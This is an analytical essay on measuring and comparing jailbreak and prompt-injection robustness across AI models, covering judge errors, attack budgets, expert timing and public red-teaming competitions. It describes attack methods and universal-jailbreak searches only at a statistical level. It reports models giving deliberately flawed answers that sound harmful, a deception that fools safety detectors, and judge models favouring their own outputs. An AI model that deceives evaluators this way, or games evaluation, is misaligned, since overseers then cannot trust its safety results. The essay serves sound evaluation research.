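Style alone can change a judge's error rate. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model retell each one as a story. The human labels stayed the same, but one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%. Another judge, LLaMA Guard, wrongly flagged more harmless answers. A model that tends to answer in narrative form could therefore look safer under the first judge because of its style. However, 50 harmful answers is a small sample, and Eiras and colleagues work at Dynamo AI, a vendor in this field. Length may matter too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which success rates fell as models wrote longer answers, and they think judge error is a plausible cause.

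Models also differ in how they refuse. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents about the danger. A simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases found none and recorded a successful attack. Such a program will raise more false alarms on a model that redirects people than on one that apologises and declines. Language models used as judges make similar errors. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often scored as harmful, though they rarely made that mistake on other models.

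Davis and colleagues also kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the language model that followed them. The reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% across three small judge models. They then split the task into narrower steps, in which the judge guessed the request from the answer alone and compared its guess with the real request. The gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank to 12 percentage points, but this method misses some real successes.

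### Answers that only sound harmful

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors, instead of refusing. The study found that this behaviour varied unpredictably even within one model family, and that more capable models did it better. The answers fooled every output-based jailbreak detector in the study.

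*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested five judging methods on 154 of these answers, and they counted between 57% and 96% of the answers as successful attacks. The paper's own method, which checks each step of an answer against web sources, still accepted 42%. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because nobody had independently confirmed that all 154 answers were wrong. Wu and colleagues also applied their method to samples of recorded successes from four public benchmarks, and it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes on three of the benchmarks.

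Whether these count as judging errors depends on how the study defines success. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. That rule makes a convincing but useless answer a true positive, whereas Wu and colleagues would call it a false positive. A model that misleads attackers will therefore look much worse on a test of compliance than one that refuses. Human labels can't settle whether a score is wrong unless the labellers use the study's definition of success.

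### Judges that favour their own family

A language model used as a judge may come from the same developer as one of the models under test. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how much judges favoured their own answers on instruction-following and coding tasks, where a program could check whether a verdict was correct. When an answer had failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so on the coding tests, but such mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts there were correct. A panel of judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it.

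Safety tests provide weaker evidence that judges favor models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to score those models more leniently. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had an OpenAI judge and a Google judge score the same mental-health conversations and found no such pattern either. However, the two judges agreed on what was harmful only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the model they were scoring. At 41% agreement, at least one judge must have been wrong about roughly 30% or more of the answers.

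A judge that favours its own family's answers could bias a red-team result in either direction. It might count more of them as successful attacks because it finds them more helpful, or fewer because it finds them more acceptable. Testers can at least rescore the answers with a judge from an unrelated developer and see whether the ranking changes.

### Labelling a sample from each model

The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from every model in the comparison. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim if those rates are high or clearly differ between models.

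Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, did much of this for FAR.AI's ranking. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers from four models and compared their labels with the automated verdicts:

| Model | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | No real successes in sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | No real successes in sample |
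| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The judge's error rates for Gemini and Grok are close, which is reassuring for a comparison between those two. Its miss rate for the Claude and GPT models is unknown, because their labeled samples contained no successes. Finding none in a random sample of 100 answers from each model still suggests a true success rate below about 4%, regardless of how the judge scored them. However, three of the four models in the published ranking are newer than the versions in this table, so the judge's error rates for them may differ.

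Human labellers also make mistakes. On their first pass, they counted five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successful attacks. Reviewers who saw neither the earlier labels nor the judge's verdicts decided that none of the five had succeeded. This second pass covered only the cases in which the labeller and the judge had disagreed, so every changed label increased their agreement. A fairer check would also have included some cases on which they agreed.

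For Gemini and Grok, Timm and colleagues also chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. This is an efficient way to find successes when they are rare, but it distorts the judge's measured error rates unless the testers adjust for it. In an invented example, a judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers. Of the flagged answers, 90 are harmful, and so are 90 of the 900 unflagged ones, so the true success rate is 18%. The judge's real TPR is 50% and its FPR is 1.2%. If people label all 100 flagged answers and a random 100 of the others, they will measure a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. With those figures, the correction formula gives an estimated success rate of zero. Giving each unflagged answer in the sample nine times the weight corrects the error rates and recovers the 18%.

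### Blinding and automatic checks

A labeller who expects one model to be weaker may score its borderline answers as successful attacks. Testers can guard against this by removing model names, mixing the answers in random order and giving every labeller some from each model. Labellers may still recognise a model by its style.

Hiding names reduces bias less when the judges are language models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), it removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own medical answers. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) put a judge's own name on cybersecurity plans without changing their content and found no sign of favouritism. Both results suggest that these judges respond mainly to the text, so hiding names, though easy, cannot replace measuring their errors.

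When the attack goal is an action, a program can often check whether it happened, as in most scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues' hijacking competition. If the goal is to make an agent transfer money in a simulated bank, the program only has to check the account afterwards, so the agent's style doesn't affect the verdict. But the program can miss successful attacks that its writer didn't anticipate. If it only checks for a payment to one particular account, an agent that sends the money to a different account owned by the attacker will be scored as safe.

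## Unequal probing effort

In the running example, 4% of attempts succeeded against model A and 9% against model B. Suppose the judge made no mistakes, but the testers sent five messages per attempt to A and ten to B. If every message has an independent 0.9% chance of working on either model, the expected success rates are 4.4% for A and 8.6% for B. The longer attempts would explain almost the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the success rates could not tell that.

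### Units of effort

An attack budget is the effort testers allow per goal or per model. The simplest unit is the target call, a request for one answer from the model under attack. Many automated attacks use a second language model to write the prompts, and requests to that model are attacker calls. Testers can also measure the budget in tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for), money, or hours of expert work.

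The unit used to measure effort can decide which model looks safer. In a hypothetical example, two models each have a 1% chance of breaking on any call, so each takes 100 calls to break on average. One provider charges 1 cent per call and the other 5 cents. Breaking the first model therefore costs $1 on average and breaking the second $5, although they resist attack equally well. If the second provider cut its price, its model would look weaker in dollar terms without having changed.

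*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring effort mainly in calls to the target model. Every attack has to query the target, while only some use an attacker model. Providers also limit how often customers can call a model and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests, so a real attacker can run out of calls. Anyone can count calls, whereas researchers who add up all the computing operations an attack needs can only guess at the number for closed models.

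The number of target calls is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a call may contain one sentence or a hundred pages, and the count excludes any work the attacker did beforehand. He and colleagues therefore report attacker calls separately.

### How the budget changes the ranking

He and colleagues ran 11 attack methods against five models on 200 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Three of the methods are small fixed sets of prompts that run out after at most eight calls to the target model. The other eight methods could make up to 100 calls per request, stopping at the first success.

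On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the ranking of two of the methods reversed as the number of calls increased. After 5 calls, TAP, which uses an attacker model, had succeeded on 60.5% of the requests, compared with 43.5% for BoN, which relies on repeated sampling. After 100 calls, BoN had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. TAP also needed fewer calls on average, 16.2 against 27.4, counting 100 calls for each request on which a method never succeeded. TAP is the better method for an attacker who can make only a few calls, and BoN may be slightly better for one who can make many.

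BoN's lead at 100 calls is less certain than TAP's lead at 5. BoN led by nine requests out of 200, and its extra calls gave the automated judge more chances to record a false success.

For someone comparing models instead of attacks, the more awkward result is that the order of the models depended on the method, even with equal budgets. These are the success rates for two OpenAI models, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and the older GPT-4o, within 100 calls:

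| Attack method | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| BoN | 92.0% | 54.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| TAP | 58.0% | 85.0% |
| PAIR | 41.0% | 78.5% |

A team that used only BoN would conclude that gpt-oss-20b is much easier to break than GPT-4o, and a team that used only PAIR would conclude the opposite. Of all 11 methods, six succeeded more often against gpt-oss-20b and five against GPT-4o, with average success rates of 61% against gpt-oss-20b and 65% against GPT-4o. But an attacker who knew which method was strongest would use ReNeLLM and break either model almost every time, so the two models are almost equally vulnerable to that attacker.

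ReNeLLM also shows why measuring effort in one unit isn't enough. It needed only 3.9 target calls per request, averaged over the five models, but it may call its attacker model many times before it sends anything to the target. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming generally needed more target calls and fewer attacker calls. No existing method with an attacker model needed few calls of both kinds. He and colleagues then designed an attack that they say does, so they have some interest in counting both, though the counts for the older methods don't depend on their attack.

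Using the same requests and judge doesn't equalise effort. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 attacks on 10 models with one dataset and one judge, but gave each attack the default settings from its original paper. This is reasonable for comparing models under a particular attack, since its settings stay the same across models. The results don't show which attack is best, because some attacks had larger budgets.

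A larger attack budget doesn't always raise the success rate much. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests and a panel of three judge models. Adaptive attacks that succeeded did so in the first one or two steps. A team that allowed 5 steps would therefore have reported a similar rate for these models to a team that allowed 50, whereas BoN's success rate on Llama was still rising long after its fifth call. Testers can't tell which pattern applies to their own tests without plotting the success rate against the budget.

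### Predicting the result of a larger budget

Running 1,000 attempts on every goal is expensive, so in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the result from 100 attempts. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells access to AI models.

Applying the formula for repeated attempts to the success rate observed on each goal gives a prediction for 1,000 attempts that is hardly any higher than the result already observed at 100. If none of the 100 attempts at a goal succeeded, its estimated chance is zero, so the formula predicts that nobody will ever reach it. If even one succeeded, the estimated chance is at least 1% per attempt, which makes success within 1,000 attempts nearly certain.

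Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, assumes instead that the chance of success varies from goal to goal according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It picks the curve that best fits the number of successes on each goal. This gives a number, a, which is small when many goals have a chance close to zero. If testers have measured the success rate within n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

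ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵃ.

Under the formula, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks by the same factor every time the budget grows tenfold. In an invented example, 100 attempts break 60% of goals and a is 0.3. The factor is 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, so the unbroken share drops from 40% at 100 attempts to about 20% at 1,000 and 10% at 10,000.

Feng and colleagues checked their predictions on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two judges and two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and about 6 at worst, compared with an average of 12.04 for the obvious approach. They also found another reversal on GPT-4.1 mini, where one attack started behind another, overtook it by the 15th attempt and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000.

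These are good results, but SABER, like the formula for repeated attempts, assumes that attempts are independent. That assumption also fails if a provider suspends the account after 50 harmful requests. The beta distribution also implies that attacks on every goal will eventually succeed. A model that never complies on 90 goals out of 100, like the invented one in the earlier table of attempts, breaks this assumption, and the predicted success rate would keep rising after the true rate had stopped.

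SABER also predicts the success rate the judge will record, including the judge's false positives. In all of Feng and colleagues' tests, the recorded success rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 72%. They provide no evidence that the method works when attacks succeed on only 1% of goals, the case in which predicting the rate without running all the attempts would be most useful.

### Published results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

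Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt-injection attacks. Against Opus 4.5, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance and all attempts were independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The observed 63% suggests that some goals were much harder than others, or that later attempts resembled earlier failed ones.

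The size of Opus 4.5's apparent advantage also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat gives a one-attempt rate of 21.9% for GPT-5.1, nearly five times that of Opus 4.5. At 100 attempts, the highest rival rate The Decoder mentions is 92%, so GPT-5.1's rate can't have been more than about one and a half times that of Opus 4.5. However, the gap in percentage points may have grown, from 17 to as much as 29.

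The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks the results down further. According to VentureBeat, attacks on an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts when Anthropic's additional safeguards were off. With the safeguards on, the 200-attempt rate fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Extrapolating from one attempt would therefore require knowing which of these settings applied.

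Comparing cards from different developers is much riskier. In a VentureBeat table, the row for single attempts shows 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 5% for OpenAI's o1. The first figure is for hijacking an agent and the second is for getting a model to write malicious code. The table shows them side by side even though the article warns that the methods differ too much for direct comparison.

### FAR.AI's cost to break a model

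FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 with the same 1,500 static attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from 67 components, most adapted from public sources. One experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500, without tailoring them to any model.

The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first stage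 less than 3% of the time, so they probably missed few universal jailbreaks this way.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

On the two weaker models, expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% under random search to 77% on Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. Grok's share was 3.5 times Gemini's under random search, but only 1.7 times with expert guidance. The order of the two models stayed the same, although a different expert might have got different numbers.

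Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing their spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Total spending was therefore roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Gemini's cost per universal jailbreak was 4.8 times Grok's, partly because universal jailbreaks were 3.5 times rarer and partly because testing each attack cost about 1.4 times as much. Only the difference in rarity clearly reflects a difference in security.

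FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the results when it describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and the full results include no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

### The cost of finding just one

An average cost per find isn't quite what a criminal would pay, because a criminal needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes candidate attacks in random order, tries each on 8 requests and discards it unless at least half succeed. The attacker runs each survivor on 103 requests in total and stops at the first that passes. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting an attack that only reaches 75% and an 80% chance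 of accepting one that reaches 85%. The expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

For illustration, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and 10% of candidates survive the first screen. The average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, which cost 35 cents. If one candidate in 50 passes both stages, the attacker can expect to spend 50 × $0.35 = $17.50 to find one. A redundancy factor of 2 would double this to $35.

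The redundancy factor raises the estimated cost to the attacker when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another. It is meant to distinguish a model with ten separate weaknesses from a model with one weakness that appears ten times. But someone who draws attacks at random from a fixed pool will find a working one just as quickly in either case. The factor therefore makes the result more useful as a score of a model's exposure but less accurate as an estimate of the attacker's cost.

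The cost also depends heavily on how cleverly the attacker tests. Timm and colleagues give figures for an attacker who screens candidates first and for one who runs every candidate on all 103 requests:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | $719 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | $838 | $2,800 |
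| Explosives | $164 | $316 | $925 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | $954 | $6,200 |

Skipping the screen makes an attack 5 to 11 times as expensive. The definition of cost matters about as much. The announcement's figure for Grok in the cyber domain is $24, which is an average per find, while an attacker who screens would pay $206. Grok is still cheaper to break than Gemini in every row, and Timm and colleagues found the same order when they varied the screening rule, the 75% threshold and the strictness of the final test, so the ranking of these two models is much more trustworthy than any dollar amount.

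### A price for finding nothing

No jailbreaks were found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost per jailbreak can't be calculated by dividing by the number found. Timm and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on that cost. If a search of this size would find three universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none is e⁻³, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the average is below three, so they use three in the cost formula as the number of successes. Without the other corrections, this makes the bound about a third of the cost of working through the whole pool.

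The resulting $14,200 is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. The bound is also the same for every model and domain with no finds, including Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the formula contains each model's own price per attempt. It therefore can't be used to rank Claude against GPT. FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varied "over a hundredfold" holds for Grok, since $14,200 is about 245 times $58, but for Gemini the ratio is only about 51.

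More importantly, the bound applies only to static attacks like the ones in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their tests of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, also found no universal jailbreaks. The Decoder reports that experts at UK AISI had already found one after six hours of work, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, so the two tests may have covered different versions. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,500 static attacks is weak evidence about what a skilled person could do in a day.

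The judge missed about 24% of real successes in the labelled sample, which probably made the counts too low as well. If it missed the same share on every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. Since 385 attacks reached that 75% threshold on Grok, the judge must have missed fewer successes on the strongest attacks, but others may have fallen just short because it missed some of their successes. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

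The test conditions weren't quite identical, although the announcement describes them that way. FAR.AI tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three models and set a lower limit on the length of its answers, though Timm and colleagues found possible truncation in under 0.1% of cases. In the first stage, Claude and GPT ran at a medium reasoning level, and Gemini and Grok at a high one. In Timm and colleagues' experience, more reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have put Claude and GPT at a disadvantage and can't explain why they did better.

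### Hours of expert work

When people carry out the attacks, time is the natural measure of effort. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and over 7 hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. A publicly known attack worked on the first model, but the second required a new one.

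In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for one recent model and about 5 hours for another from a different provider. Jailbreaking a single model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A ranking of models by how long they take to jailbreak for biological misuse could therefore be quite wrong for fraud or harassment.

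Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and the institute doesn't name the models or offer its figures as a comparison of particular products. The figures seem to come from one successful search per model, so luck could have affected them a lot. If two models are equally hard to break and the chance of a break is the same in every minute, one search will take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. The failure of the known attack is stronger evidence that the second model was better defended. The six hours that the institute later spent on GPT-5.5 can't be compared with these figures, because that jailbreak was for cyber requests, not biology.

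Repeated timings would be more informative, but evaluators must then decide how to count a test in which time runs out before the model breaks. In a hypothetical comparison, four testers attack each of two models for up to eight hours. Model A breaks after 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours. Model B breaks after 4 hours in one test and holds for the full eight hours in the other three.

Averaging only the tests that ended in a break gives 3 hours for A and 4 hours for B, which makes the models look similar. But this leaves out B's three best results. Statisticians call those results censored, because the time to a break is known only to be longer than eight hours. Survival times in a drug trial are censored in the same way when patients are still alive at the end.

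One way to include the censored tests is to divide the total testing hours by the number of breaks. A has 12 hours and four breaks, or 3 hours per break. B has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 hours and one break, or 28 hours per break. This estimates the average time to a break if the chance of a break is the same in every hour. B's estimate is very imprecise because it is based on a single break, and its 95% interval would run from about 5 hours to more than 1,000. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because testers may try known attacks first, which makes early breaks more likely, or learn the model's defences and speed up.

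Another way is to count each test that didn't break the model as eight hours, which gives averages of 3 hours for A and 7 for B. This is how He and colleagues treat target calls when they count a surviving request as 100. This method needs no assumption about what happens after the limit, but the average depends on the limit, so an average from an eight-hour test isn't comparable with one from a twenty-hour test.

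The simplest summary is the share of tests still unbroken at each point in time. After eight hours it is 0% for A and 75% for B. If some testers stop early, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics counts each test for as long as it ran. Suppose that of four tests, one ends in a break after 1 hour, one stops after 2 hours because the tester is called away, one ends in a break after 4 hours, and one runs for all eight hours without a break. After the first break, 3/4 of the tests are unbroken. The second break is in one of the two tests still running, so the estimated share falls by half to 3/8, or 37.5%. Counting the interrupted test as unbroken would give 50%, and leaving it out would give 33%. The method assumes that testers who stop early don't do so because they are stuck.

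Total hours can mislead when many people contribute them. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. If the chance of a break were the same in every hour, the reasoning behind FAR.AI's bound would put the average time to a break at more than 330 hours. But if 200 people had each spent five hours, none of them would have worked for the seven hours that the institute's experts needed for their second model.

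A well-known jailbreaker announced a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from a different model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dispute still shows that testers can't measure how long a break takes until they agree on what counts as one.

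### Equal budgets or effort until success

Testers can give every model the same budget and count the successful attacks, or keep attacking until each model breaks and record the effort required. Equal budgets are easier to plan and defend. They stop a team from persisting longer with the model it expects to break, and they suit a buyer worried about attackers with limited patience.

The difficulty is choosing the budget. If it is too small, all the strong models score zero, and if it is too large, all the weak ones score close to 100%. A large budget can also hide differences between models. In tests by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM succeeded within 100 calls on 99% of the requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 97% for gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model, but it needed an average of 2.5 calls on the first and 7.1 on the second. A budget that separates models well one year may not do so the next. The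 UK AI Security Institute found in capability tests that raising the limit on computing power changes both how able AI agents appear and how fast they seem to improve.

Testing each model until it breaks is closer to what a determined attacker does, and it saves effort on weak models while giving more information about strong ones. But the testing may never end, so it needs a limit, and the comparison can mislead if that limit differs between models. Suppose a team gives up on A after 8 hours but continues with B until it breaks after 15. The team broke only B, but B was also unbroken at 8 hours, so the result doesn't show that A is harder to break.

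Stopping at the first break also leaves testers not knowing how many other attacks would work. Testers who stopped there could not have found that 385 expert-guided attacks were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. A single false positive can also end the test early, so a person should confirm each break before testing stops.

Testers can combine the two approaches by setting the same effort limit for every model, stopping work on a goal at the first confirmed success, and recording the calls, money and hours used up to that point. Anyone can then calculate the success rate at any lower limit and the effort each success took. If some models need more testing for a precise result, testers can raise the limit for those models, as long as they still compare all the models at the limit they share.

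## Testers who learn and adapt

Two models can get the same number of attempts and still get different tests, because testers improve as they work. In the running example, the team made 100 attempts on model A and then 100 on model B. Suppose the models are equally hard to break, and practice steadily raises the testers' chance of success from 2% on the first of the 200 attempts to 11% on the last. They would then expect about 4 successes on A and 9 on B, which is what they recorded.

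Alternating single attempts between the models would have given an expected 6.5 successes on each. But alternating doesn't solve every problem, because a tester who finds a technique that works on one model will soon try it on the other.

### Practice, carryover, familiarity and steering

Testers improve with practice, whichever model they attack. They get used to the interface, learn what the judge accepts as a success and stop spending time on ideas that never work.

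Carryover occurs when testing one model changes a tester's results on the next. Testers carry over particular techniques, so the size of the effect depends on which two models they test and in what order. A technique that breaks a well-defended model may also break a weaker one, but a crude technique that worked on the weaker model may be useless against the well-defended one.

Testers may know one model better than another before the comparison starts. A developer's red team may have spent months on the company's own models and a few days on a competitor's. Changing the order of testing doesn't correct for this difference.

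Testers also steer their effort towards whichever model seems weakest. In an invented example, a tester makes five attempts on each of two models, and every attempt has a 20% chance of success. The tester then makes another 95 attempts on the model with more successes, tossing a coin if they tie. On average, the measured success rate is 20.5% for the model that gets the extra attempts and 10.5% for the one the tester drops. The dropped model's rate is usually low by chance, because five attempts are too few for luck to average out.

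Pooling the attempts of many such testers removes this bias, because a tester who drops a model early adds only five attempts to its total. But pooling introduces another bias if skilled and unskilled testers choose different models. Suppose experts succeed on 6% of attempts against A and 12% against B, while novices succeed on 1% and 2%, so B is twice as easy to break for both groups. If experts make 80% of the attempts on A but 20% of those on B, the pooled success rates are 5% for A and 4% for B, which makes A look less safe than B even though it is safer.

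### Fixed attacks or adaptive ones

A team can rule out learning during the test by sending every model the same static attacks, but the comparison can still be biased by which model the attacks were developed on. Suppose a team tries 1,000 candidate attacks on A and keeps the 100 that work. B is equally weak, since 100 of the candidates also work on it, but only 50 of them are among those the team kept. When the team sends its 100 chosen attacks to both models, all of them break A and half of them break B. (In practice, some would fail on A the second time because models' answers vary.) A looks twice as weak as B because the team chose attacks that had already worked on A.

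Static results also tend to understate the risk. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Adaptive attacks are more realistic, but their results also depend on the tester's skill and how well that skill suits each model. Even the choice of static attacks can have this effect, as when FAR.AI's expert roughly halved the ratio between Grok's and Gemini's rates of universal jailbreaks. The team therefore has to choose between giving every model the same test, which may suit one model's weaknesses, and searching for each model's weaknesses, possibly with more effort or skill on some models than on others.

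Testers can partly address this problem by spending equal effort developing attacks on each model, running every attack on all the models, and reporting the results separately by the model each attack was developed on. They can then exclude from each model's results the attacks developed on it and check whether the ranking changes. For two models, this means comparing how often attacks developed on A break B with how often attacks developed on B break A. That comparison still depends on the testers having searched equally well on both.

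Models can also rank differently under fixed attacks than under live attackers. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of the 13 models to hijack, by a wide margin. But when they replayed a sample of the successful attacks against every model, 45% worked on Gemini, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to hijack both times. The sample included at most nine successful attacks per model in each scenario, so scenarios in which participants had hijacked Gemini repeatedly counted for less.

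### Three rounds of public competition

Gray Swan's competitions are the largest body of human red-teaming that compares models side by side, and developers of the tested models help fund them. The UK AI Security Institute also funded the 2025 agent challenge and handled appeals against the automated judge (Gray Swan, 2025).

The competitors attacked simulated agents in all three of these rounds or, in the newest, models in a wider "hazard hunt":

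| | Agent challenge, March–April 2025 | Hijacking competition, reported March 2026 | Hazard Hunt, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million conversations | 271,588 conversations | 5.7 million messages |
| Successes | 62,000 (3.5%) | 8,648 (3.2%) | 157,308 (2.8%) |
| Models ranked | 22 | 13 | 24 |
| Range of success rates | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% | 0.3% to 11.4% |

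The overall rates are similar, but we can learn almost nothing from them about whether models have become safer. The newest round counts each message as an attempt, while the earlier ones counted each conversation as one. The goals and models also differ. For the hijacking competition, Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn off any filters that their services apply by default, whereas Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in October 2026 that models on the public platform have their guardrails on.

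The testers have also changed. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports Fredrikson's view that fewer people are able and willing to attack leading models because the work has become more technical. He also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The relaunched platform includes beginner challenges and training certificates, so some of the testers who attack models in next year's round may have been trained by the platform.

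Testers within a round also differ widely in skill. According to Gray Swan's figures for November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 testers (26%) broke anything. A model's results could therefore depend as much on which testers chose to attack it as on how many did.

### Where the competitors spent their effort

In the 2025 challenge, testers made more attempts on the hardest targets than on the easiest. Gray Swan's table covers 20 models that were available throughout. The five with the lowest success rates received about 104,000 attempts each on average, and the five with the highest received about 68,000.

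The prizes probably explain this. The main leaderboard counted unique breaks, so breaking the same model on the same goal a second time earned nothing. The top five testers tied at 924, and speed decided their order. The challenge had 44 goals, and 924 is 21 × 44, so they had probably reached the maximum score. A tester near the maximum has only the hard cases left. If the best testers made an unusually large share of the attempts on the strongest models, as in the invented example with experts and novices, the published rates would understate the difference between strong and weak models. We can't tell from each model's totals whether that happened.

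Testers could also choose among goals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper that followed the 2025 challenge, reports that attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. (These rates are much higher than the 3.5% in the table, so they must use a different denominator.) If two identical models had exactly those rates, and testers used hidden attacks 20% of the time on one and 50% on the other, the overall success rates would be 10% and 16%. Comparing the models separately on each kind of attack removes this difference.

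OpenAI's o3 was one of two models that joined the 2025 challenge towards the end, and it received 13,958 attempts, far fewer than the models that had been there from the start. Its success rate was 2.50%, almost the same as the 2.56% for OpenAI's older o1. But the people attacking o3 had already had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that worked on other models, while o1's rate included everyone's early failures. According to the paper, o3's late arrival may have inflated its rate. If so, o3 may well have been the safer of the two. Prizes for the first person to break a particular model on a particular goal could have increased the effect by drawing skilled testers to new models.

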